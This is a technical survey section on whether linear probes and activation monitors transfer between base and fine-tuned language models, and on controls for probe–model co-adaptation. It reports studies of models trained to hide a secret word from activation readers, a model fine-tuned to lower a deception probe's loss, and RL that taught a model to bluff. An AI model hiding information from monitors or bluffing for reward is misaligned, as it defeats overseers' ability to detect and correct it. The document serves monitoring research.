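Published comparisons often omit the score needed to detect one-sided transfer. For Qwen2.5-14B and its instruction-tuned version, Tsatsos reports 0.899 for the base probe on the base model, 0.926 for the same probe on the tuned model, and 0.951 for a probe fitted to the tuned model. The score of the tuned model's probe on the base model is missing. If that score is x, the interaction is 0.924 − x, which would be close to zero for x = 0.92 and a substantial 0.12 for x = 0.80. Both probes were post hoc, so neither result would show co-adaptation,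 but the four scores would give a baseline for judging a joint run.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports the same three cells for probes that classify statements as true or false in Mistral-7B. On statements about Spanish–English translation, the base model's probe was 88.8% accurate on the instruction-tuned model, while that model's own probe was only 84.1% accurate. So a model's own probe isn't always the best one for it, even when the probe is fit entirely post hoc. S(F, F) is therefore not always the highest score that any probe could get on F, although people tend to treat it that way.

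The most striking matched disadvantage comes from readers that are much more complex than linear probes. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word internally without revealing it, then trained a separate reader on each copy's activations. In the setting with the clearest effect, a reader trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for readers trained on a copy with a different secret and only 35% for readers trained on a copy with the same secret. With recovery rates as the scores, the formula for the average interaction gives roughly −0.72.

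Linear probes could still find the word inside the reader, so the reader had apparently learned not to report a word that was present throughout its training. The copies' weights didn't change while the readers trained, so this was not co-adaptation in either direction. A linear probe has far less capacity to learn this, and the effect may not carry over. Still, it's a reason to check the sign of the interaction as well as its size.

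### The scale of the scores and the choice of test set

An interaction can also appear or disappear because of how AUROC behaves near its maximum of 1. Moving from 0.95 to 0.98 takes a larger improvement in the separation between the classes than moving from 0.65 to 0.68. Tsatsos therefore converts AUROC to a measure called d′, the distance between the average scores of the two classes divided by the spread within each class. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then

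d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a d′ of 1.19. Suppose that a better model and a better probe each add exactly 1 to this, with no interaction at all. Each swapped cell then has an AUROC of 0.94, and the joint pair has 0.99. Computed from AUROC, the interaction is about −0.09, which could hide a real positive interaction of similar size.

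For the invented results above, converting AUROC to d′ makes little difference to the interpretation. The interaction in d′ is 0.10 for high transfer and 1.43 for low transfer. When matched scores are above about 0.95, it's worth calculating the interaction in both AUROC and d′. If the signs differ, the AUROC result depends on the scale.

A matrix also describes only the texts it was built on. *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, an informal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios, held it fixed, and fine-tuned the model to lower the probe's loss on the same kind of scenario. The probe then performed better on new role-playing examples but worse on deception prompted in other ways, so the model effect was positive on one test set and negative on another. With a joint run, the interaction could also differ between test sets, so the test texts should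 include some from outside the training distribution.

### Swapping activations and swapping text

The term "cross-model generalisation" is used for two different tests. In an *activation swap*, the texts stay the same and a probe reads another model's activations. All the swapped cells above are activation swaps. In a *text swap*, the probe still reads its own model's activations, but that model processes text that another model wrote.

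The cross-model test of Obeso and colleagues swaps text between models. They trained one of their adapter-and-head detectors on each of five chat models, using that model's own annotated answers. The models came from four families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. All five then answered the same 2,000 test prompts, and every detector scored every model's answers. In the resulting five-by-five table, detectors performed almost as well on other models' answers as on their own, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of each other.

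This table can't reveal co-adaptation, although it looks like a cross-model probe matrix. As Obeso and colleagues note, checking another model's answer means passing it through the monitoring model. The head, its adapter and the underlying model stay together in all 25 cells, so the head always reads activations from the network it trained with. Every cell is therefore a matched score S(i, i) on a different set of texts. Even a completely private convention between a head and its adapter would go undetected, because the test never separates them. For example, the low-transfer joint probe, which scores 0.62 on B's activations, could still score 0.90 on text that B wrote if F processed that text.

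An activation swap wouldn't have been possible for most of these pairs anyway. The head for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights and can't be applied to the longer activation vectors of the 70-billion-parameter model. Testing these detectors for co-adaptation would take several joint runs on the same model.

The text swap does test whether a detector depends on something peculiar to the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues conclude that their detectors mostly capture signs of factuality that hold across models, and the small differences support this. Detectors on larger models did better on every model's answers, although with the same adapter settings a larger model also gets more adapter weights. All the detectors did better on answers from smaller models, probably because a large model's answers include correct facts that a smaller detector's model hasn't learned and can't confirm.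 Because scores depend on both the detector's model and the model that wrote the answers, the gap between a detector's scores on its own model's answers and on other models' answers isn't an interaction, even within the text-swap table.

They also varied the training text. A detector for Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well whether it learned from Mistral's own answers or from those of Llama-3.1-8B, with AUROC differing by at most 0.02. This helps anyone who wants to reuse expensive labels, but the head and adapter were again trained together on one model and never moved to another.

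Some experiments change the activations and the text at once. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. They fitted post hoc probes to each version to detect harmful responses, then tested every probe on the five other versions. All 30 swapped cells were above chance, and the best scores came from layers 32 to 48. But they recorded the activations while each version produced its own responses, so a swap changed the text as well as the model.

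That doesn't undermine the finding that the probes transfer, since they did so despite changes in both the text and the activations. But it would make a low score hard to interpret, because the unfamiliar text might have caused the failure rather than the unfamiliar activations. The six versions also answered the same 350 questions, so a swapped probe could be tested on questions it was trained on, while cross-validation kept test examples out of the training data for the matched cells. This could raise the swapped scores and make the interaction look smaller than it is. Running one fixed set of held-out answers through all six versions would remove both problems.

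## Controls that separate co-adaptation from drift and error

A low swapped score can come from co-adaptation, from drift that would have happened without any probe, or from a mistake in the experiment. Refitting a probe and swapping probes between training runs are the main ways to tell these apart.

### What a refitted probe can show

A linear probe refitted to the fine-tuned model F at the same layer can use any direction, including the one the joint probe uses. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the refitted probe will find linearly readable information even if F and the joint probe have co-adapted.

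The exception is estimation error. A probe with 4,096 weights can overfit a few hundred statements and then score below the joint probe on new ones. A strong weight penalty can also lower the score if the activations vary only slightly along the useful direction, because reading a small signal takes large weights. It's better to refit on labelled texts that F never trained on. F has already learned to separate its training texts, so many directions may separate them perfectly, and fitting on those texts doesn't show which directions will work on new ones. If the refitted probe still scores slightly below the joint probe, a poor fit is the most likely reason.

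A refitted probe can learn an encoding specific to one model as easily as a shared one, so a high score for a refitted probe and a low score for an old one don't prove co-adaptation. Ordinary drift can produce the same result. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes to two chat models and tested them, unchanged, on updated versions of those models. Fine-tuning with adapters often lowered the AUROC, even though no probe was used in the fine-tuning, and new probes fitted to the updated models recovered most of the loss. The gap between transferred and newly fitted probes can be even larger across unrelated models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* includes probes that predict, partway through a solution to a maths problem, whether it will be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, probes from other models had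 an AUROC of about 0.52, while probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79.

### Swapping probes between seeds

A seed swap applies the probe from one joint run to the model from another run that differs only in its random seed. If the swapped probe fails, comparing its score with that of a probe refitted to the second model helps explain why.

| Run 1's probe on model 2 | Probe refitted to model 2 | Likely explanation |
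|---|---|---|
| High | High | Both runs encode the property in much the same place |
| Low | High | Model 2 encodes the property somewhere else, through a private convention or drift that varies with the seed |
| Low | Low | Model 2 doesn't have the property in linear form at this layer, so the swap can't test for a convention |
| High | Low | The refit went wrong, perhaps for lack of labels |

Run 2's own joint probe would do almost as well as the refitted one in this comparison, but refitting lets researchers use the same procedure on models that never had a joint probe. They can also swap the refitted probes between runs. If the refitted probes transfer and the joint probes don't, the two models share an encoding that the joint probes underuse.

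The seeds have to change the probe's starting weights. As the gradient calculation showed, an adapter at the probed layer first writes along the probe's initial direction. If two runs start with the same random probe, both adapters start with the same arbitrary direction. The probes may then work on each other's models, while a third run with a different starting probe would reveal the mismatch. The order of the training texts should vary too, because the errors in each batch determine how the probe and model change next, and two runs with the same order can make the same accidental changes. Varying the starting probe and the text order separately shows which of them causes a mismatch.

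Some recipes start the head at zero or fit it before fine-tuning, instead of initializing it randomly. A head that starts at zero passes no gradient to the model on the first step. With balanced classes, the head's own first step is along the difference between the two classes' average activations in the base model. This direction is nearly the same in every run, so good transfer between seeds is a real property of the recipe. When the recipe fits the head before fine-tuning, each run can use a different sample of the labelled texts, so that the swap still tests some variation.

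Papers use "seed" for different things, so it helps to check what a reported seed controls. In Duan's main experiment, the five seeds select different subsamples for training the probe. The three seeds in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* change the data splits, the anchors and the probe training. Both experiments keep the models fixed, so their seeds measure how stable the probes are. Duan also trained independent adapters on safety data and found that they damaged the base model's probes by similar amounts. This rules out the possibility that the damage came from one unusual training run, but two adapters can damage a probe equally and still move the encoding in different directions. Only swapping probes between the adapters would test whether they moved it in the same direction.

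### The same swap without a probe loss

Swapping post hoc probes between several versions of G, the model fine-tuned without the probe's loss, shows how much of a mismatch ordinary drift would cause. With these as the plain runs, the comparison of interest is

excess interaction = mean interaction between joint runs − mean interaction between plain runs

using the interaction defined for the matrix. If joint runs have a mean interaction of 0.50 and plain runs 0.10, drift accounts for about 0.10 and the probe's loss is associated with the other 0.40. If plain runs also reach 0.50, there is nothing left for co-adaptation to explain.

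Even a large excess may arise simply because the probe's loss moved the model further, since models that move further have more room to diverge. To control for this, researchers can measure how far the activations at the probed layer moved from the base model's and lengthen the plain runs until the distances match. They can also attach a probe to the plain runs but block its gradient from reaching the model, which keeps the rest of the setup the same. This doesn't work if the recipe's only other loss is the KL penalty. The adapted model starts out identical to the base model, so the penalty is already zero, and without the probe's gradient the model never changes. The plain runs then need another objective, such as predicting the next token.

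Several runs against one fixed probe would separate the model's adaptation to the probe from the probe's adaptation to the model. In these runs only the model adapts, and it adapts to the same direction every time. If the post hoc probes from these runs are interchangeable and the joint runs' probes aren't, the likely cause is that the joint probes started in different places and moved during training.

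### Confounds that can raise or lower the interaction

Some common choices bias the interaction in a known direction.

| Confound | Usual effect on the interaction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The swapped model's scores have a different scale or offset | Raises it, for accuracy at a fixed cutoff | Report AUROC beside accuracy |
| Matched scores are near 1 | Lowers it or hides it | Convert to d′, or use a harder test set |
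| The layer is the one with the best matched test scores | Raises it | Fix the layer in advance |
| The layer is the one with the best swapped test scores | Lowers it | Fix the layer in advance |
| Each model reads text that it wrote | Usually raises it | Run one fixed set of texts through every model |
| The probe is flexible enough to learn quirks of one model | Raises it | Use linear probes, and measure capacity with control tasks |
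| The adapter didn't load | Makes it exactly zero | Compare outputs and activations with the base model's |
| There are too few training runs | Either direction | Train more runs, and treat runs as the unit of analysis |

A change of scale or offset is the easiest to recognise, because accuracy at the old cutoff falls while AUROC holds.

When AUROC is near its ceiling, it can hide losses that matter in practice. One of Duan's probes, which detects high-stakes prompts, had a median AUROC of 0.983 on the base models. Across all the updates, its AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 0.117. Reporting recall at a low false-positive rate alongside AUROC would reveal a similar loss in a seed swap.

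Layer selection adds a bias because the highest of many noisy scores is partly high by luck. If researchers choose the layer that works best for matched pairs on the test set, this luck inflates the scores in the matched cells but not in the swapped cells. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* avoids this bias for its ordinary probes by reading all models at 80% of their depth, a depth chosen before the comparison.

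Text written by one of the tested models can distort the results in ways that depend on the design. When each model reads its own text, a low swapped score may be due to unfamiliar text. If every model reads text written by F, all probes may score higher on F, which would look like a better model rather than an interaction between probe and model. Text written by people or by an unrelated model avoids both problems. Self-written text can also change the number of positive examples. In one safety test in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, only 1.0% to 4.8% of the answers from three newer models were unsafe. One test split for OLMo-3 contained no unsafe answers, so its AUROC could not be calculated.

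The number of cells in a matrix overstates its precision. Five joint runs produce 20 swapped cells, but only five of the runs are independent observations, because every cell shares its model and its probe with other cells. Resampling whole runs therefore gives a better error estimate than treating the cells as separate observations. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for a simple average extends 4.3 standard errors either way (assuming roughly normal variation), compared with 2.8 for five runs. Two joint runs give only one interaction, so its variability can't be estimated.

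### Control tasks and probe capacity

The worry that a probe might learn the task itself predates the worry about joint training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

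A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps a probe even if the layer doesn't represent grammar better. A similar problem could affect a comparison between B and F if fine-tuning makes names or topics easier to recognise.

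Later work disputed how to interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control in which every word has one random label is unlike natural language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best model for it is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that representations can't themselves encode the information a random task needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and reports that this measure requires less tuning of the probe.

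Control tasks still catch real errors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used one to reject six apparent successes of a nonlinear probe on a task about the colours of objects. The probe ranked the right answer in its top ten more than 82% of the time, but it did so by exploiting how often each colour occurred as an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to AUROC. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The 50 probes in the main experiments had learned more than position,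 since all of them beat the second control, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other.

Probe capacity is a minor concern for the matrix, because every cell uses a frozen model and a linear probe. In a joint run, the adapter can also memorise, and it has far more capacity than the probe, so the control should train both. For statements about cities, for example, the control could assign each city a random label, use that label for every statement about the city, and test on new statements about the same cities. If the adapter and probe learn these labels easily, some of their score on the real task may come from remembering which cities tend to appear in false statements.

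### Llama and Mistral without joint training

The Llama–Mistral comparison shows that a cross-model test can strongly suggest co-adaptation where there is none. Neither model was trained jointly with a probe, yet ordinary probes transferred between them averaged an AUROC of only 0.480 on trivia.

The average of 0.480 hides a lot of variation. For one science question set, probes that predict the correct answer had an AUROC of 0.196 when moved from Llama to Mistral. This is well below chance, so they ranked most pairs backwards, and reversing their sign would have given 0.804. On the same questions and transfer, probes that predict the model's own answer averaged 0.695, with a standard error of 0.172 over three seeds. An unfamiliar coordinate system seems to make the results arbitrary, and sometimes strongly wrong, more than it uniformly weakens the signal. A seed swap that gave scores far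 above and below 0.5 would also suggest a change of coordinates.

Anchoring works because it describes each text by the angles between its activation and those of 300 reference texts. Rotating all of a model's activations together leaves these angles unchanged. The recovery to 0.940 with anchors is therefore good evidence that the models organise much of the information similarly. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the anchored probes used all layers and the ordinary ones used a single layer. The 0.966 for probes on their own models is also an average over six models, not just Llama and Mistral. Neither difference could account for a gap of this size.

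A learned map between models leads to a similar conclusion. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a map between the 70-million and 160-million-parameter Pythia models on ordinary text, without labels for the probed properties. They mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's coordinates and applied the smaller model's probes unchanged. The probes' average accuracy across eight classification datasets was similar to that of probes trained directly on the larger model.

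If a map or anchors repair a failed seed swap, the information was present but in different coordinates. Both co-adaptation and drift can change coordinates, so telling them apart still requires the plain runs.

### An adapter that didn't load

The opposite mistake is to miss a difference because the test never ran the fine-tuned model. In an informal 2026 experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, probe scores were bit-for-bit identical at all four saved checkpoints of a training run. The names of the saved adapter weights contained an extra component that the loading code didn't expect. The software skipped the weights without reporting an error, so all the scores came from the base model. The mistake invalidated about ten hours of evaluation.

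The experimenters then added a check that ran the same input through the base model and the loaded checkpoint. It stopped if the largest absolute difference between the two sets of logits (the raw scores for each possible next token) was 0.01 or less. The difference was 0.000 before they fixed the names and 0.654 afterwards.

In a cross-model matrix, this error makes F's column an exact copy of B's. The interaction is then zero however strongly the probe and model have co-adapted, and a careless reader could mistake this for good transfer. The joint probe's matched score would usually drop too, so comparing it with the score recorded at the end of training can help catch the error.

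For joint runs, it's better to compare activations at the probed layer as well as logits. A KL penalty keeps the outputs close to the base model's, so a correctly loaded adapter could change the logits only slightly. The check should also compare checkpoints with one another, because a nonzero difference from the base model doesn't prove that the right adapter loaded. Duan also tested whether the way the adapter was attached affected the results, by merging each adapter into the model's weights and comparing that with applying it at run time. The median difference in the change in AUROC was 0.0000, so the method of attachment did not explain the damage to the probes.

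### Why cosine similarity can mislead

It's tempting to skip the swap and compare the probes' weights directly. The cosine similarity of two probes u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It treats all directions in activation space equally, even though a probe's weight along some direction affects its scores only if the activations vary there.

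Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries, with variance 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83 because the probes differ only in the second entry, which hardly varies. The reverse can happen too. If the variances are 0.001 and 1, the probes (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but their scores have a correlation of −0.82.

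Joint training makes this problem more likely. The probe's gradient is (p − y)h, so weights along directions where the activations are always close to zero receive almost no update. Without weight decay, they keep their random starting values. These leftover weights have no effect on either model, but they can give two heads from different seeds a low cosine similarity.

Weighting by the covariance of the activations, Σ, corrects for this:

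cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

This is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. Its numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is the correlation between their scores on the data. It stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, provided the probes and covariance change accordingly.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well a probe's similarity to a reference probe trained on the target dataset predicts its transfer to that dataset within one model. For truthfulness datasets on Llama-3.3-70B, a linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in the transferred probes' AUROC, compared with 44% for the ordinary cosine. On a set of general language tasks, the figures were 94% and 6%. Weighting by only the variance of each activation entry, without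 the covariances, reduced the 94% to 0.2%, so standardising each entry separately isn't enough.

They also explain why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the separation between the classes in a probe's scores (the d′ used earlier). Under their assumptions, AUROC is Φ(s/√2), and the weighted cosine with the best linear probe is close to s/√(4 + s²) when the best probe separates the classes very well. At s = 1 these are 0.76 and 0.45, and at s = 2 they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line. The result depends on roughly balanced classes and a reference probe close to the best possible one. With references that used the difference between class averages, the weighted cosine explained only 79% of the variance.

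To apply this to a seed swap, researchers would use the covariance of run 2's activations to compare run 1's probe with a probe refitted to run 2's model. The refit needs labelled texts, and anyone who has those can measure the swapped AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is therefore more useful for explaining a swap's result than for replacing the swap. For example, if the ordinary cosine is low and the weighted one is high, the probes differ mainly in weights that don't affect their scores on that model.

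## How well probes transfer when no probe took part in training

The swapped scores from a joint run are hard to interpret without knowing how much a probe's score usually drops when developers fine-tune its model for some other reason. Several researchers have measured this drop, often because they wanted to reuse old monitors on new models. No probe influenced training in these studies, so co-adaptation can't explain their results.

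### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

The labels came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar alarming words. For example, it includes a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Each probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt it hadn't trained on, and chose the layer using only the training prompts. In each model, a direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe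 one, and the last column gives the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

| Base model | Successor | Base probe on base (AUROC) | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
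| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

Moving the base probe to a successor changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. The 95% intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow because the test folds share most of their training data. Changes were similar on a second test set, ranging from −0.015 to +0.053. This set contained 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark the probes never trained on.

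The successor's own probe still outperformed the transferred one in all eight XSTest comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.033. So an old probe can keep its score and still miss something a refitted probe would detect. The gap was less consistent on OR-Bench, where the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B's own probe led by 0.060, but the base probe led by 0.028 on the instruction-tuned Math model.

Good ranking didn't guarantee a usable cutoff either. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, even though AUROC had hardly changed.

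Some of the transfer may be easy because every model receives the same words, and those words partly reveal the answer. A classifier given only short character sequences reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench, where the base probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. A probe for something the model has to compute, such as whether its own answer is wrong, might transfer less well.

In most of the earlier results that Tsatsos reviews, a base model's features survive instruction tuning. Shrivastava and Holtzman found that linear probes often transfer from base models to their instruction-tuned versions. Kissane and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders (learned dictionaries of features) by replacing a chat model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. On Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting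 text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. On Gemma v1 2B, however, the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

### How a direction can rotate without lowering the score

A direction can turn by 30° or more while a probe fitted to the old direction loses almost no performance. This is possible because a linear probe's output changes only when activations move along its weights, and the classes can also move apart in other directions.

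Suppose activations have two entries, and in the base model unsafe prompts average (1, 0) and safe ones (−1, 0). Within each class, both entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. For a probe that uses only the first entry, the class averages are two standard deviations apart, so d′ is 2 and AUROC is 0.92.

Now suppose that the averages in the successor are (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6). The line between them has rotated by 31°, but the first entry is unchanged, so the old probe still has an AUROC of 0.92. A refitted probe can also use the second entry, which raises d′ to 2.33 and AUROC to 0.95. In this example, the line rotated because the successor kept the old encoding and added to it.

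The averages could also rotate by 31° without moving further apart, to about (0.86, 0.51) and (−0.86, −0.51). The old probe would then keep cos 31°, or 86%, of its original separation, and its AUROC would fall to 0.89. Even this loss is small, because the cosine falls slowly at first. A rotation of 60° would halve the separation and lower AUROC to 0.76, and the probe would fall to chance only at 90°.

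In both versions the old probe keeps 86% of the separation that a refitted probe could get. Tsatsos uses as a benchmark the rule that, if the two classes form equal round clouds, the share kept is the cosine of the angle between the old and refitted probes. For the four distilled models, the rule predicts shares of 82% to 86%. The measured shares were higher, at 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%.

The old probe can keep more of the separation than the rotation predicts if the new separation lies along a noisy direction. If the second entry in the example had a standard deviation of 2 in the successor, a refitted probe could make little use of it and would reach a d′ of only 2.09. The old probe would then keep 96% of the available separation, although the line between the averages would still have turned by 31°. More generally, Tsatsos suggests that part of the measured rotation lies in directions that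 don't affect the probe's output. The evidence is thin because the estimates for individual models are imprecise and the instruction-tuned models show no consistent pattern. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, the probe kept 88%, whereas a rotation of 17° predicts 95%. The transferred probe also gained the most on this model, so its AUROC must have risen because the classes were easier to separate in the successor, not because the probe fitted it especially well.

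The rotation is also not specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction, and it rotated the direction for prompt length more. An angle of 30° in a joint run would therefore be very weak evidence about the probe's part in training.

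### Text positions and answer positions

A probe's transfer can also depend on whether it reads the text itself or the place where the model prepares its answer. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on German texts written by either a person or an AI. Linear probes and simple classifiers based on word sequences both separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their d′ by an average of 0.34.

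Laubrock concludes that post-training mostly left the representation of the text unchanged and changed how the model turned it into an answer. There were exceptions, including one of the four models that Laubrock traced on negated statements, in which the lower layers' representation of the statement contributed strongly to the change in the answers.

One of Laubrock's experiments comes close to the control that a joint run needs, because it trained a model on labels for the same property that the probes read. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data changed the model's answers a lot, improving them on newspaper and textbook passages but inverting them on chat messages. The probes at the text positions changed little. On the chat messages, the new answers followed those of a probe trained on news texts in the base model, as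 if fine-tuning had taught the model to read out an existing direction. If joint training did the same, a base probe would transfer well at the text positions, and joint training would not have required a private convention between the probe and the model.

A probe that reads activations closer to the answer may have to handle activations that change whenever the model's behaviour changes. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that learned to bluff. They gave a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct small logic problems, each with facts, rules and a goal, and asked whether the goal could be derived. Then they ran reinforcement learning with a reward for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. In some runs, honesty collapsed and the model answered "derivable" to at least 80% of the problems where that was false.

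Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe for the correct answer before the reinforcement learning and never used it in the reward. When they applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models, it still ranked derivable problems above underivable ones reliably, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. At its original cutoff, however, it classified 55% to 98% of the underivable problems as derivable.

Their scores had risen above the cutoff but mostly stayed below those of the derivable problems. On a balanced test set, the old cutoff would therefore give an accuracy of at most 72% in the best case and 51% in the worst, even if the probe got every derivable problem right. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, a new cutoff halfway between the class averages would give an accuracy of about 84% at an AUROC of 0.92 and 95% at 0.99. The direction w still separated the classes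 well, and most of the failure came from b.

In the runs that ended honest, including some that had bluffed for a while and recovered, the probe was 91% to 99.6% accurate at its original cutoff, so the shift accompanied the change in behaviour. Perhaps the probe had learned a mixture of what is true and what the model is about to answer. The two would usually have agreed before the reinforcement learning, so the labels couldn't have been used to separate them. After the collapse, the answer part would push underivable problems towards "derivable", while the truth part would preserve the ranking.

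Supervised fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Shi and colleagues in which fine-tuning made a model worse at saying when it didn't know something. Probes fitted to the base model still separated answerable from unanswerable questions when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model.

### Swaps between fine-tuned siblings

A test for co-adaptation must swap probes between models trained in similar ways from the same base. The six harmfully fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct from Weckauff and colleagues meet this condition, although each was trained on different data. Their probes for harmful responses worked above chance in all 30 swaps.

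Weckauff and colleagues also fitted probes for whether the model described itself as misaligned when asked. These probes transferred even better, although the directions for self-description, computed as differences between class averages, were sometimes far apart. The cosine similarity between the directions for models trained on risky financial advice and on insecure code was only 0.13, an angle of about 83°. Based on the angle alone, one would expect a probe to keep very little of its separation.

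Three things could explain why the probes transferred well despite the low cosine. The probes were logistic regressions, whose weights need not point along the difference between the averages. The cosine was averaged over layers, including late ones where similarity dropped. Cosines between raw activations can also be unstable, because a handful of entries have very large values. Tsatsos found raw cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single pair of models, depending on the training prompts and layer.

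The self-description probes had an easy task, however, because Weckauff and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's response, so the probes could learn to recognise the words of the answer, such as a high or low rating. Each probe also did not work consistently on the other property, even within one model, and for these six sibling models, changing the property reduced the probes' performance more than changing the model did.

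Bersia and Gaintseva ran a larger set of swaps on their copies of Qwen3-8B that use a secret word without revealing it. They had trained 20 copies, covering five words, two styles of keeping the secret and two mixtures of training data. They trained a linear probe to identify which of the five words a copy was hiding, using one style, one mixture and one of four kinds of prompt, and tested it on every other combination.

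That gives 16 conditions and 240 swapped cells at each layer. In 192 of those cells, the models change as well as the prompts. Chance is 20%. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the trace of the secret word transfers across many prompting and training conditions.

This result is encouraging for plain transfer but is an optimistic baseline for a seed swap. All the copies were trained with the same random seed, and copies that hide the same word were trained on overlapping conversations. They could therefore share accidental properties that depend on the seed or the data.

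Another probe in the same study had to tell apart the five secret words and the unmodified model, and it identified the unmodified model every time, even on arithmetic prompts. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the activations in a way that a linear probe could easily detect. Probes for the secret word still transferred between copies that had been trained differently, although researchers sometimes take such a change as a warning that old probes will fail.

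### Where transfer weakens

The largest loss in these studies came from fine-tuning that targeted the property the probe was meant to detect. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on synthetic documents, such as news articles and company reports, to give models four unusual behaviours. The documents refer to invented companies and people as if they were real. To test whether this affected how the models distinguish real things from invented ones in general, they fitted truth probes to each unmodified model, using ordinary factual statements, and applied the probes to statements about whether various things exist.

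On Qwen3-14B, the old probes' AUROC for telling real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65, averaged over the four behaviours. On Llama-3.3-70B it fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

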